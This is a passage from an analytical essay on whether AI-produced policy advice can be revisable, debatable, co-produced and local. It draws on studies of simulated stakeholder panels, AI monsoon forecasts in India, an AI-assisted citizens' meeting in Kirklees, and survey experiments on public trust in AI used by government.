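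The graduates and their families took no part except as people to observe and simulate. Their absence matters most for the choice of how to measure success. The officials routinely use the time it takes 80% of a crowd to leave, which ignores how long the last fifth wait. In a crowd of 13,000, that is 2,600 people, probably including many who walk slowly or use wheelchairs. An official did ask about disabled people, but somebody in a wheelchair might also have questioned the 80% measure.

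### Simulated stakeholders and Germany's energy transition

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, go much further and simulate the participants themselves. They used one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to develop and choose a pathway for Germany's energy system to 2050:

1. The language model plays five experts, in fields from energy policy to public behaviour. They debate and agree on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, each with three possible states, such as low, medium and high.
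2. The simulated experts score how far each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of every other, from −3 to +3, and how confident they are. This takes 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores.
3. A separate program adds up the influences on each factor and moves it to the state with the most support. The program repeats this in five-year steps to 2050, with random disturbances. Ten thousand runs give a large set of possible pathways.
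4. The language model plays ten stakeholders, including industry, labour unions, households and environmental groups. They narrow the pathways to four, agree on criteria such as cost and fairness, and choose one pathway.
5. The language model plays three modelling experts, who turn the chosen pathway into figures such as carbon prices.

In the fourth step, each simulated stakeholder gives every criterion a weight, and the panel agrees on one score for each pathway on each criterion. A pathway's total is

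average over the ten stakeholders of (weight × score, added up over all criteria)

Because all ten use the same scores, only their average weights affect the ranking. Unions and investors might disagree about whether a pathway is fair, but the panel has to settle on a single fairness score before it calculates anything. Ross and Ross also told the panel to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and to choose another only if it could justify an exception. The preference is understandable, since Germany officially aims to reach net zero sooner, by 2045, but it largely settled the main goal before the simulated stakeholders had any input.

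An alternative to ordinary expert panels would be useful because the panels are expensive and usually small, forceful members can dominate them, and there may be no record of who disagreed. Ross and Ross say their method can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost for each further run. Poorer countries could then afford analyses that only well-funded institutions produce now. Researchers could also change the panel's membership, for example by adding more industry representatives, and see whether the choice changes.

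Ross and Ross published the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words and give outsiders much more to check than most human workshops or panels do. The carbon price in the chosen pathway barely moves until 2040 and then jumps in 2045. According to the documentation, the jump came from a random change in policy strictness, though a reader who saw only the figures could think the stakeholders had bargained for a delay. Checking everything would be hard, since the transcripts alone would take about 17 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and most of the code isn't public.

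### Can simulated stakeholders stand in for real ones?

Ross and Ross present their method as an alternative or supplement to existing ways of building scenarios, and they allow for people to intervene at any stage. But they also describe the chosen pathway as "stakeholder-preferred". An official who used that phrase to defend a policy would be relying on an argument like this:

1. A language model can accurately produce the views and priorities of each affected group.
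2. The groups have consented to this form of representation, or their consent is unnecessary.
3. Simulated stakeholders can make concessions on the groups' behalf.
4. The simulation will raise any serious objection that the groups would raise.
5. An agreement among simulated stakeholders can therefore stand in for an agreement among real ones.

Ross and Ross report no comparison with real stakeholders, so the accuracy of their panel is unknown. A researcher could test it by giving the same four pathways to real unions, companies and households and comparing their weights with the simulated ones. Better models will probably do well on such a test for groups that publish their opinions, but they will have more trouble with divisions inside a group. "Consumers and households" includes a tenant with an old gas boiler and a homeowner with solar panels, and one simulated person represents both.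 Li and colleagues warn that simulations may also reproduce stereotypes. A model also cannot supply information that nobody has given it, such as the roommate's decision to put off treatment before Sutton described it.

A pollster, or a researcher with a language model, may estimate what union members think without the union's permission. But anyone who claims that the union took part in a decision needs its consent. The AIDS activists' claim to speak for patients was debatable, but patients could challenge it, and dissatisfied activists could leave and form their own groups. German unions, by contrast, have no way to dismiss the simulated union.

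Bargaining requires the power to give something or withhold it. Suppose that nine of the ten simulated stakeholders care only about cost, on which pathway A scores 5 and pathway B scores 3. The tenth represents the regions and cares only about land use, on which A scores 1 and B scores 5. Pathway A wins with an average score of 4.6 to B's 3.2. In real negotiations, a region might delay the power lines that A needs until the government offered compensation or a different route. The AIDS activists had this kind of power because trials needed patients. Even if a simulated region accepts a compromise, real residents can still go to court. The real fisheries group in Louisiana did not prevent a lawsuit, and a simulated one would have been even less likely to.

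Ross and Ross instructed the simulated stakeholders to argue and not to agree too quickly, so the stakeholders object during the workshop. But Ross and Ross also required the panel to reach a single outcome on every item. A real participant can refuse that outcome, walk out or tell a newspaper that the question was unfair. She can also come back five years later, when the power line is next to her house and she knows what she minds about it. Published transcripts help people object only if they know that a simulated version of them took part.

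The argument therefore fails, however accurate the model is, because even a model that predicted a union's position perfectly would have no authority to accept a deal for the union's members. The method is more useful for preparing for a negotiation than for replacing one. Advisers could run the panel first, find the likely disputes, and then show a real union the weights and arguments that the language model had given it. The union's officials would probably find mistakes, as the university's officials did with the simulated graduation. If their corrections can change the criteria and the choice of pathway, the union will have helped to produce the advice. If advisers skip that meeting, they should say that a language model chose the pathway while playing the stakeholders.

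## Whether it fits the place it is for

Co-production often makes advice more local. A swimmer who helps produce the advice on the sea wall, for example, brings knowledge of her own beach. But residents and experts could work together for months and still rely on a flood model built for a rocky coast when theirs is sandy.

Advice has locality if it fits conditions in the place it is for, draws on knowledge that people there hold, and comes from an adviser who answers to institutions there. To answer to an institution, an adviser must be someone it can question, correct or dismiss.

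Advice can have any one of these without the others. A foreign consultant with good satellite data might map a town's flood risk accurately without speaking to residents or having to answer to the council. A company might collect fishermen's memories of past storms and feed them into a national model that averages them away. The town's own engineer, whom the council can dismiss, might copy a design from a town with half the tidal range.

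People need advice in a language they can read, but translating it doesn't make it fit their area. A Dutch flood plan translated perfectly into Bengali was still designed for the Netherlands. Street-level detail doesn't guarantee that advice fits the area either, because software can produce a figure for every street by estimating between two tide gauges fifty miles apart.

Naming a region in the prompt does even less to make advice fit a particular country. Badekale and Akinfaderin (2025), in *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa*, asked a small language model for energy policies and gave it 94 documents from United Nations climate conferences to draw on. They had good reason to try this, since many African countries lack the detailed data that standard models need. A climate expert gave the answers an average of 0.993 out of 1 for relevance to the prompt.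 But the prompt named a region of more than forty countries, so an answer could score almost perfectly for relevance and still be wrong for every country in the region. Badekale and Akinfaderin acknowledge that the model may have a Western skew, and suggest adding national climate reports.

### Developing countries and the IPCC

Most of the scientists who wrote the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, worked in rich countries. After participants from developing countries objected, the panel set up a special committee on their participation, paid for more of their delegates to attend, and eventually split the leadership of each working group between a developed and a developing country. Even so, governments negotiated the first climate treaty under the UN General Assembly rather than the panel. Developing countries had a majority in the Assembly.

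A dispute in 1995 showed why the objection mattered. Economists writing for the second assessment valued deaths from climate change by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Poor people can pay less, so a death in a rich country counted for about fifteen times as much as one in a poor country. This was a standard method, and better local data on incomes would only have made the result more precise. Developing countries objected strongly, and governments did not endorse the figures in the summary they approved. Most of the panel's authors still came from rich countries, but its summaries needed the consent of governments from around the world, so poorer countries could challenge the measure itself.

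*Knowing and Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026) makes a similar complaint about IPBES, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity. It finds that an IPBES assessment marginalised Indigenous knowledge, and attributes this partly to limited diversity in the team, but also to the body's rules and to prevailing ideas of what counts as credible knowledge. If so, recruiting authors from more countries would solve only part of the problem, because the new authors would have to follow the same rules.

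### Ebola burials in West Africa

The bodies of people who die of Ebola are highly infectious, and in much of West Africa relatives traditionally wash and touch the dead. During the 2014 epidemic, health authorities therefore sent teams in protective suits to take bodies away, often giving the family little role. Liberia's government ordered cremation in the capital, Monrovia, against the customs of most people there. Some families hid sick relatives or buried their dead in secret, which exposed them to the infection the rules were meant to prevent.

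In November 2014 the World Health Organization published a new burial protocol, which it had prepared with the Red Cross and with Christian and Muslim organisations. Trained teams still handled the body, but relatives could now help dig the grave, and Muslim families could choose a shroud and a dry form of the ritual washing. In December, Liberia opened a burial ground outside Monrovia as an alternative to cremation.

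The evidence that these changes made people more willing to accept safe burials comes mainly from firsthand accounts by families, burial teams and health workers. It is plausible, but nobody ran a controlled trial comparing the old rules with the new ones during the emergency. More treatment beds, faster collection of bodies and the efforts of local leaders came in the same months, so the later fall in infections doesn't show how much the protocol contributed. Resistance also continued, and people in Guinea were still attacking Red Cross burial teams in early 2015.

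The protocol does show how advisers can use local knowledge without giving up a medical requirement. Infection control required that relatives not touch the body, but they could still come to the grave, and people who knew the mourning customs could explain how much that mattered.

### Four chatbots and nine environmental problems

Hamish van der Ven and colleagues tested whether chatbots favour some kinds of environmental solution over others, using OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude 2. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) reports that three researchers each asked all four chatbots 14 questions about each of nine problems, including deforestation and the decline of fisheries. They coded the 1,512 answers for several kinds of bias.

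The chatbots mostly proposed incremental changes, such as public education and cleaner technology. They relied heavily on Western science and gave little attention to local and Indigenous knowledge, although they mentioned that Indigenous peoples were especially vulnerable. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven adds that nearly all the answers omitted the term "environmental justice", and that the chatbots blamed governments far more often than businesses or financial organisations. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* describes a similar bias towards expertise from rich countries.

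Van der Ven and colleagues tested four models that are now more than three years old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But each company's newer model was as biased as its older one, which is some reason not to assume that the bias will go away by itself.

The published examples also ask general questions, such as who causes a given problem, without naming a place. A chatbot that answers these with general science hasn't failed to fit any particular place. A stricter test would ask about one fishery and check the answer against what people there know. Calling incremental proposals a bias also assumes a view about how much change is needed. Van der Ven thinks modest measures are far too weak for problems this urgent, and he may be right, but a fishing village might know its waters well and still prefer a new rule on net sizes to an end to economic growth.

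### Climate proposals in Ravensthorpe

Researchers can also supply a language model with local documents. In *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026) did this for Kirklees, a district in northern England, in partnership with its council. Their assistant, built on the open model Llama 3.3, searched scientific, national, regional and council documents before answering.

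The researchers then held two half-day meetings at a community centre in Ravensthorpe, a week apart in April 2026. Fourteen residents worked without the assistant at the first meeting, and 15 others used it at the second. Most of the 29 were women of Pakistani background, and the researchers sought people who are seldom heard in climate debates. At both meetings, residents discussed their concerns and then possible solutions before writing proposals. Facilitators from the charity Hope for the Future typed the second group's questions into the assistant and read out its replies.

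Two council climate officers and a university researcher scored the 42 proposals from 0 to 10 without knowing which group had written them. These are the average scores for overall quality.

| Scorer | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Gain in per cent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First officer | 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 31 |
| Second officer | 4.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 34 |
| Researcher | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 45 |

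Spaiser and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of about 37%. The gain in points is easier to interpret, because all three scorers saw nearly the same difference. The researcher's percentage is higher only because the researcher marked everything lower. The group using the assistant did better largely because it wrote fewer poor proposals. Both groups wrote some that scored 7, 8 or 9, so a council that could fund only the best two or three might have gained little from the assistant. The group using it also wrote fewer proposals overall, 18 against 24, because consulting it took time.

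The differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated the proposals as independent even though they came from only two meetings. One well-informed resident could have improved several proposals. The facilitators also had another week of practice before the meeting with AI. To separate the assistant's effect from these other influences, Spaiser and colleagues would need many more meetings, varying whether the ones with AI came first or second.

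The trial is even weaker evidence that the assistant's advice fits the place. When one table asked how climate change affected Ravensthorpe, the assistant said it had no specific information about the place, and in the same reply called it a suburb, a rural area and a village. It then listed risks identified for Kirklees as a whole, including flooding near rivers, which some people at the table seem not to have known about. Someone mentioned rats, but the conversation soon returned to crops and the river. One extract can't show that the assistant pushed a local concern aside, but it illustrates how that could happen.

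Some residents who used the assistant rated their own knowledge of climate change lower afterwards, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know. But the facilitators worried that people would come to trust their lived experience less, and Spaiser and colleagues take this possibility seriously. If residents stop mentioning what they have seen because a machine sounds better informed, the final advice could contain less local knowledge, even though the tool is full of local documents.

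The council officers judged whether each proposal was feasible in Kirklees, which is a reasonable measure of fit from the council's point of view. Nobody asked other residents of Ravensthorpe to score the proposals. The charity later ran a workshop where 28 participants planned campaigns for their ideas, so they still had to persuade the people with power to act on them.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

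In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) calls this the largest such programme in the world. Farmers who plant after a first burst of rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, so they need to know when continuous rain will begin on their own land. India's weather service already predicted when the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor predictor of when rain will start elsewhere.

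*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compares six AI weather models and one conventional model on forecasting the local onset of the monsoon. The programme used two of the AI models, one from Google and one from a European forecasting centre. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers fitted the forecasts to farmers' decisions. They defined onset as the first typical five-day wet spell with no damaging dry spell in the following month. Farmers in focus groups generally did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon, so the researchers also ruled out any onset date before the monsoon reached Kerala.

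Aitken and colleagues also wanted each forecast to improve on what a farmer would already expect. Average dates from past years are a poor guide to this, because they ignore the fact that the farmer can see whether the rains have come. Her expectation should follow this rule:

P(onset this week, given none so far) = P(onset this week) ÷ P(no onset before this week)

In one region, past records gave a 9% chance that the rains would begin in the week after 26 June. If they had not begun by then, the chance rose to 42%, which implies that they begin after 26 June in about 21% of years (0.09 ÷ 0.42). Beyond one week ahead, the AI models alone did not reliably beat estimates like these, but a blend of the models and the historical records did. The ministry sent out the blended forecasts.

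The messages gave probabilities instead of telling farmers when to plant. A farmer with irrigation or a wage from another job can risk planting early, while one with no savings may want near certainty, and the forecasters could not know each farmer's situation. Each forecast covered a square of two degrees of latitude and longitude, more than 200 kilometres across, but the forecasts were still far more useful for the farmers' decisions than a precise date for Kerala.

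According to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, a minister told parliament that the forecasts were sent by text message to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, in five languages. In an unusual year, when the monsoon arrived early in the south and then stalled for more than two weeks, the forecasts predicted the pause and scored about 20% better than average dates on a standard measure of error.

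That score leaves out some failures of the service. In seven of the grid squares, the rains that mattered to farmers had begun before any forecast went out, and in five more a forecast went out one to three days after they began. This happened partly because messages continued until the national weather service, which defined onset differently, had declared it over at least half a square. Following that definition made the advice fit farmers' fields less well. Leaving these cases out is a fair way to judge the model, but a farmer who was told to expect rain that had already started would judge the service differently.

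Telephone surveys in two states found that 31% to 52% of farmers changed their planting decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better sign of a forecast's value than higher yields, because a cautious farmer may sensibly choose a hardier seed that produces less. This holds only if farmers understand the forecast. The surveys also relied on farmers' own accounts, and IANS mentions no comparison group, so some farmers might have changed their plans anyway. An earlier experiment is more convincing on this point. Researchers gave a local forecast to about 250 villages, and farmers changed their decisions in response, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth.

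India's weather service has since launched forecasts for individual blocks, which are subdivisions of districts, with an error of about four days, Outlook Business reports. But *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) still lists weak local advice among the threats to small farmers who depend on rain. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports plans to take the Indian model to 30 countries within two years. The weather models will be easy to move, but somebody will have to ask farmers in each country what they count as the start of the rains.

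### When places want different things

One Indian farmer's decision to plant early does little harm to her neighbours, but a sea wall can stop sand from drifting along the coast to the next village. Suppose the sea rises by the amount in the higher forecast, and the wall causes the village to lose land worth 25 million. The town's costs are the same as in the original table, leaving out the beach.

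| Option | Cost to the town | Cost to the village | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wall | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Buyout | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Advice that fits the town, uses its residents' knowledge and is accountable to its council could recommend the wall, while equally local advice for the village would recommend against it. Critics of local advice can fairly object that it lets a community protect itself in ways that harm others, or refuse to host something a whole region needs, such as a power line. Louisiana's cancelled river diversion raises the same problem.

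The objection defeats a version of locality that gives every place a veto, but answerability demands less than that. The burial protocol let families shape the funeral but did not let them decide whether to expose their neighbours to Ebola. A community can be entitled to have its knowledge used and its objections answered without being entitled to pass its costs on to others. Larger governments can abuse this argument by calling any local resistance selfish. A table that lists the costs place by place helps people check whether the resistance is selfish and whether the government is abusing the argument.

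Advisers to the town and the village should therefore use the same forecasts and publish one table, and residents of each place should check their own column. An AI system could easily do this work, but it could just as easily write the town a report that leaves out the village, so both councils need to see everything it gives either of them.

The shared table also shows where a bargain is possible. Choosing the buyout over the wall costs the town 10 million more and saves the village 25 million, so any payment between those amounts from the village to the town would leave both better off. But this assumes that the town has a right to build. If the village has a right to its shoreline, the town would have to pay it at least 25 million for permission to build a wall that saves the town only 10 million, so the town would choose the buyout and pay for it itself. The buyout is the better choice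 in both cases, and the argument is over who pays for it. A county government that answers to both places could settle that, but the adviser can't settle it by calculation.

Adding up the columns also involves a judgement. If the village is poor, its land is cheap, and losing it will look like a small cost for much the same reason that deaths in poor countries did in 1995. The villagers could reasonably ask the adviser to show the number of homes they would lose alongside the sale value of those homes.

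## How people judge AI advice in experiments and surveys

People might reject advice that is revisable, debatable, co-produced and local simply because an AI system wrote it, or accept advice that has none of these properties. Researchers usually study such reactions with vignettes, short descriptions of an imagined situation. They give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. If the versions differ in only one way, that difference probably explains any clear gap between the groups' answers.

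### Wind turbines in Germany

Germany wants to build wind turbines faster, and a pilot project there has explored using AI to find sites. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 German citizens to judge one of two ways of choosing sites. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Some participants read that an AI system proposed turbine sites using data on geography, the local population and residents' acceptance of turbines. The others read that a citizens' council made the first selection. In both versions, officials at a regional authority made the final decision. Participants then rated the process on scales from 1 to 5. In the table, a positive number means the council scored higher.

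| What participants judged | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether people like them could take part and have influence (input legitimacy) | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput legitimacy) | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Whether it would achieve its goals (output legitimacy) | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Whether they accepted and agreed with the decision (output legitimacy) | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

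Only input legitimacy differed clearly, and the difference was small. The other intervals are narrow, which is fairly good evidence that AI made little difference to how fair the process seemed in this case.

However, the version without AI also had a citizens' council, so participants may have missed the council rather than disliked the AI. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed four versions, with and without AI and with and without a council. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that German planners do not routinely use such councils. The gap might have been smaller if the researchers had compared AI with ordinary planning.

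An earlier experiment suggests that the council may not be the whole explanation. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an April 2019 experiment in which 572 members of a German volunteer panel were shown the European Union's annual budget. Participants read that politicians had set the budget, that an AI system had set it, or that politicians had passed a budget the system suggested. No version included a citizens' council, but adding AI suggestions still lowered input legitimacy by 0.26 points out of 5. It made no detectable difference to throughput or output legitimacy.

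When AI decided alone, input legitimacy fell by 0.49 points and throughput legitimacy by 0.35, and participants also rated the results lower. The panel was not representative, since about 59% of participants had a tertiary education. They also gave the existing process, in which politicians decide alone, only 1.9 out of 5 for input legitimacy, so they were comparing AI with a process that they already felt gave them little say.

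The wind experiment also tested whether people accept AI more readily in an emergency. About half of the participants read a statement in which the economics minister, Robert Habeck, called energy a weapon and said that security depended on renewable power. The statement had no detectable effect on acceptance of AI, though it might have made people more willing to accept an unusual method or more anxious to have a person who could answer for the decision.

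This was a weak test because many participants who did not see the minister's statement were probably already thinking about national security. The survey took place in summer 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These participants still rated the role of national security at about 2.8 out of 5, compared with about 3.4 among those who saw the statement.

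People's verdicts on the decision were much more closely related to their views of wind power than to the use of AI. On a standardised scale, where 0 means no relationship, the figure was 0.63 for attitudes to wind power and about 0.03 for the choice between AI and the council. This suggests that many people judge a process partly by whether they like its outcome, although it does not prove cause and effect because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which 50% of people accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Participants in their own study came from the general public, and residents near a proposed site might have judged both processes more harshly.

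### Losers' consent

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the acceptance of a decision by people who wanted a different one. It is a better test of advice on contested decisions than average approval, which can be high even when a minority rejects the whole process. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could increase losers' consent.

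The researchers recruited 181 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic applicants. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

About half of the participants had previously given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a chart showing a language model's prediction of each interviewee's position on the proposal. Those who saw the chart could open an interviewee's profile and hear that person describe relevant experiences in their own voice. On average, they opened four profiles and listened to six minutes of audio.

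| Outcome | Effect of seeing the chart, in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

An effect of 0.71 standard deviations is large, typically enough to lift an average participant above about three-quarters of those who did not see the chart. Participants trusted the process more without coming to like the policy, which is what losers' consent requires. But the effect on their willingness to abide by the decision was about half as large and much less certain.

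These figures apply to people who had not taken the AI interview. Among those who had, the chart's effect on trust was only about 0.18, which is 0.53 smaller. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. Each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people, so the size of this reduction is very uncertain. If it is real, co-production carries a risk, because people who have given an hour of their time may be harder to satisfy with an explanation afterwards.

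The comparison also favors the chart, because participants who did not see it received little more than the result and a sentence or so of justification. One of them told the researchers that a percentage would have made the result more believable, so a plain table of votes might also have raised trust. Some participants who saw the chart wanted arguments as well as experiences. One objected that majority support was "not a reason" and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business.

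The AI system in this experiment interviewed people and predicted their views, but did not advise anybody. The results are therefore evidence about how to explain a decision to people on the losing side, and only indirect evidence about whether they would accept a decision based on AI advice.

### Naming AI as the author

Other researchers keep a text the same and change what readers learn about its author. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did this with a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. A random sample of the population is better for estimating public reactions than a panel of volunteers. Participants read an article, laid out like a BBC news page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). For about half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

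The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and readers' interest in learning more about basic income by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy. People who doubt an article may still like the policy, since many will already have had a view of it.

Unfamiliarity seems to explain part of the penalty. Before showing the article, the researchers gave about half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Judging from the figures, this appears to have reduced the loss of perceived accuracy from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08, although the researchers had expected it to increase suspicion. Over half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so the same label might have less effect now.

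For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Participants read conversations in which someone asked for health advice, and were told that the answers came from a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They rated the credibility of the advice on diet and chest pain at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT.

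These gaps are about twice as large as the one Wang and colleagues found. The task may explain some of the difference, because people have more to lose from bad advice about chest pain than from an inaccurate article. The comparison also matters, because Wang and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, while Landrum and colleagues compared AI with a qualified professional. Landrum and colleagues' participants may have rated the nurse higher for her licence as well as rating the AI lower.

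Participants' ratings depended about as much on what the advice recommended as on its source. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going straight to an emergency department with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice scored 0.34 points lower on average, and 0.48 points lower in the chest pain case. It scored lower whether it came from a person or a machine.

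Participants who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as somewhat more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent, though both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13). The results still suggest that naming AI as the source could make advice more credible to one group and less credible to another, as an endorsement from a disputed institution can.

Both of these experiments changed only the name of the author, so they cannot show whether readers find text that AI actually wrote more or less convincing. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 307 people that considers both who wrote a government report about possible futures and who readers thought had written it. An official could avoid readers' objections to the name by hiding the use of AI, but not their objections to the writing. The experiment measures how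 convincing people find a report and how willing they are to read it. Neither outcome measures legitimacy, since a reader can find a report convincing without knowing whether anyone consulted the people it affects.

### Trust in government and loss of control

People can welcome what AI does for a government and still feel that they are losing control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) found both reactions in a preregistered experiment with about 1,200 people in the UK. Each participant read about three tasks: handling taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. Some versions described officials doing the work as they do now, while others described AI doing it and the advantages of using it.

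Average trust in government was 3.21 when officials did the work and 3.71 when AI did it with the advantages described. But the feeling of losing control also rose, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

The increase in trust does not show that people prefer AI to officials, because the AI version promised improvements while the other only described current practice. Participants might have been just as pleased to read about better-run offices with human staff. One of the two trust questions also asked whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", and reading about faster service would naturally affect the answer.

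Other participants read about the advantages together with one of three warnings:

- the government could become dependent on AI and lose the human skills to do without it;
- people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions fully;
- nobody might be able to see clearly how the AI reached them.

Each warning lowered trust in AI below trust in officials. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 with officials to between 5.36 and 5.43 with AI after a warning, and about two-thirds or more of participants now wanted the state to use less AI.

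Wuttke and colleagues fear "failure by success", in which early improvements encourage governments to use more AI until the public notices the drawbacks. Their experiment shows that people dislike these drawbacks when somebody points them out, but not that people will notice them unprompted or care as much after several years of faster service.

A survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found a similar division between results and process. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how confident people were in 2025 that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations.

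| Expectation | Confident |
|---|---:|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where they use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six, and 22% were confident about five or six. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or did not know, so many people have no settled opinion. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, and so did people who knew more about the technology. Enthusiasts may have chosen to learn more about AI, so teaching people about it would not necessarily reassure them.

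### Agreement and conflict

Studies agree most clearly that people prefer AI as an adviser to AI as a decision-maker. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) found this in three UK studies. Participants wanted AI to inform politicians, citizens and experts, but to have considerably less weight than any of them. In the EU budget experiment, participants likewise objected much more to decisions by AI alone than to AI suggestions that politicians passed.

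Most of the measured penalties are also modest. The table shows the main ones as a share of each scale's full range. These shares are only a rough guide, because the researchers asked different questions.

| Researchers | Comparison | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wang and colleagues | AI label, against no label | Accuracy of the article | 4% |
| Lünich and colleagues | AI proposals, against a citizens' council | Input legitimacy | 6% |
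| Wuttke and colleagues | AI with advantages, against officials | Feeling of control | 6% |
| Starke and Lünich | AI suggestions, against politicians alone | Input legitimacy | 7% |
| Landrum and colleagues | ChatGPT, against a nurse | Credibility of the advice | 8% |
| Starke and Lünich | AI alone, against politicians alone | Input legitimacy | 12% |
| Wuttke and colleagues | AI with a warning about dependence, against officials | Feeling of control | 22% |

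The penalties also tend to be smaller when people are asked about the consequences of the advice rather than its source. Landrum and colleagues found a smaller gap when they asked whether the patient should follow the advice than when they asked whether it was credible. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the label affected ratings of accuracy but not support for the policy. An official who wants to know whether residents will oppose a sea wall should therefore not rely on a survey of how much they trust AI.

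The results on fairness seem to conflict. AI suggestions made no detectable difference to perceived fairness in the German experiments, yet only 35% of people in the OECD survey expected fair treatment from governments that use AI. Part of the explanation is that the survey had no comparison with human officials, whose fairness people might doubt just as much. The survey also covered unspecified future uses, while the vignettes described a definite procedure in which people made the final decision. Lünich and colleagues mention a German survey in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions, and suggest that people are more pragmatic when considering a particular problem.

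In the studies by Haesevoets and colleagues, people thought AI contributed more to the quality of outcomes than to participation or process. But when Starke and Lünich added AI to a decision by politicians, participants did not expect a better outcome. Both findings can be true because the studies asked different questions. People can believe that good results are AI's main strength and still doubt that it would improve a particular budget.

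The subject of a decision probably also matters. Participants in the UK studies considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content, so findings about tax processing may overstate how acceptable AI would be in a dispute over who loses their home. Landrum and colleagues included one question with a moral side, about whether a woman should freeze her eggs, and varied the political slant of the answer. Participants did not consider the AI sources less biased than the nurse, so AI did not benefit from a reputation for neutrality.

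### Tests of the four properties

None of these researchers set out to test revisability, debatability, co-production or locality as defined here. The closest comparisons are these.

| Property | Closest comparison | Why it is not a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Revisability | Wuttke and colleagues' warning about dependence on AI | It concerns whether a government could stop using AI, not whether the advice changes for good reasons |
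| Debatability | Their warnings about decisions that people cannot challenge or understand | They concern appeals and explanations, not assumptions, value weights or omitted options |
| Co-production | The citizens' council in the wind experiment, and the AI interviews on workplace policies | The council appeared only in the version without AI, and the interviews could not affect the result |
| Locality | None | The wind experiment mentioned local data, but did not vary how well the advice fitted a place |

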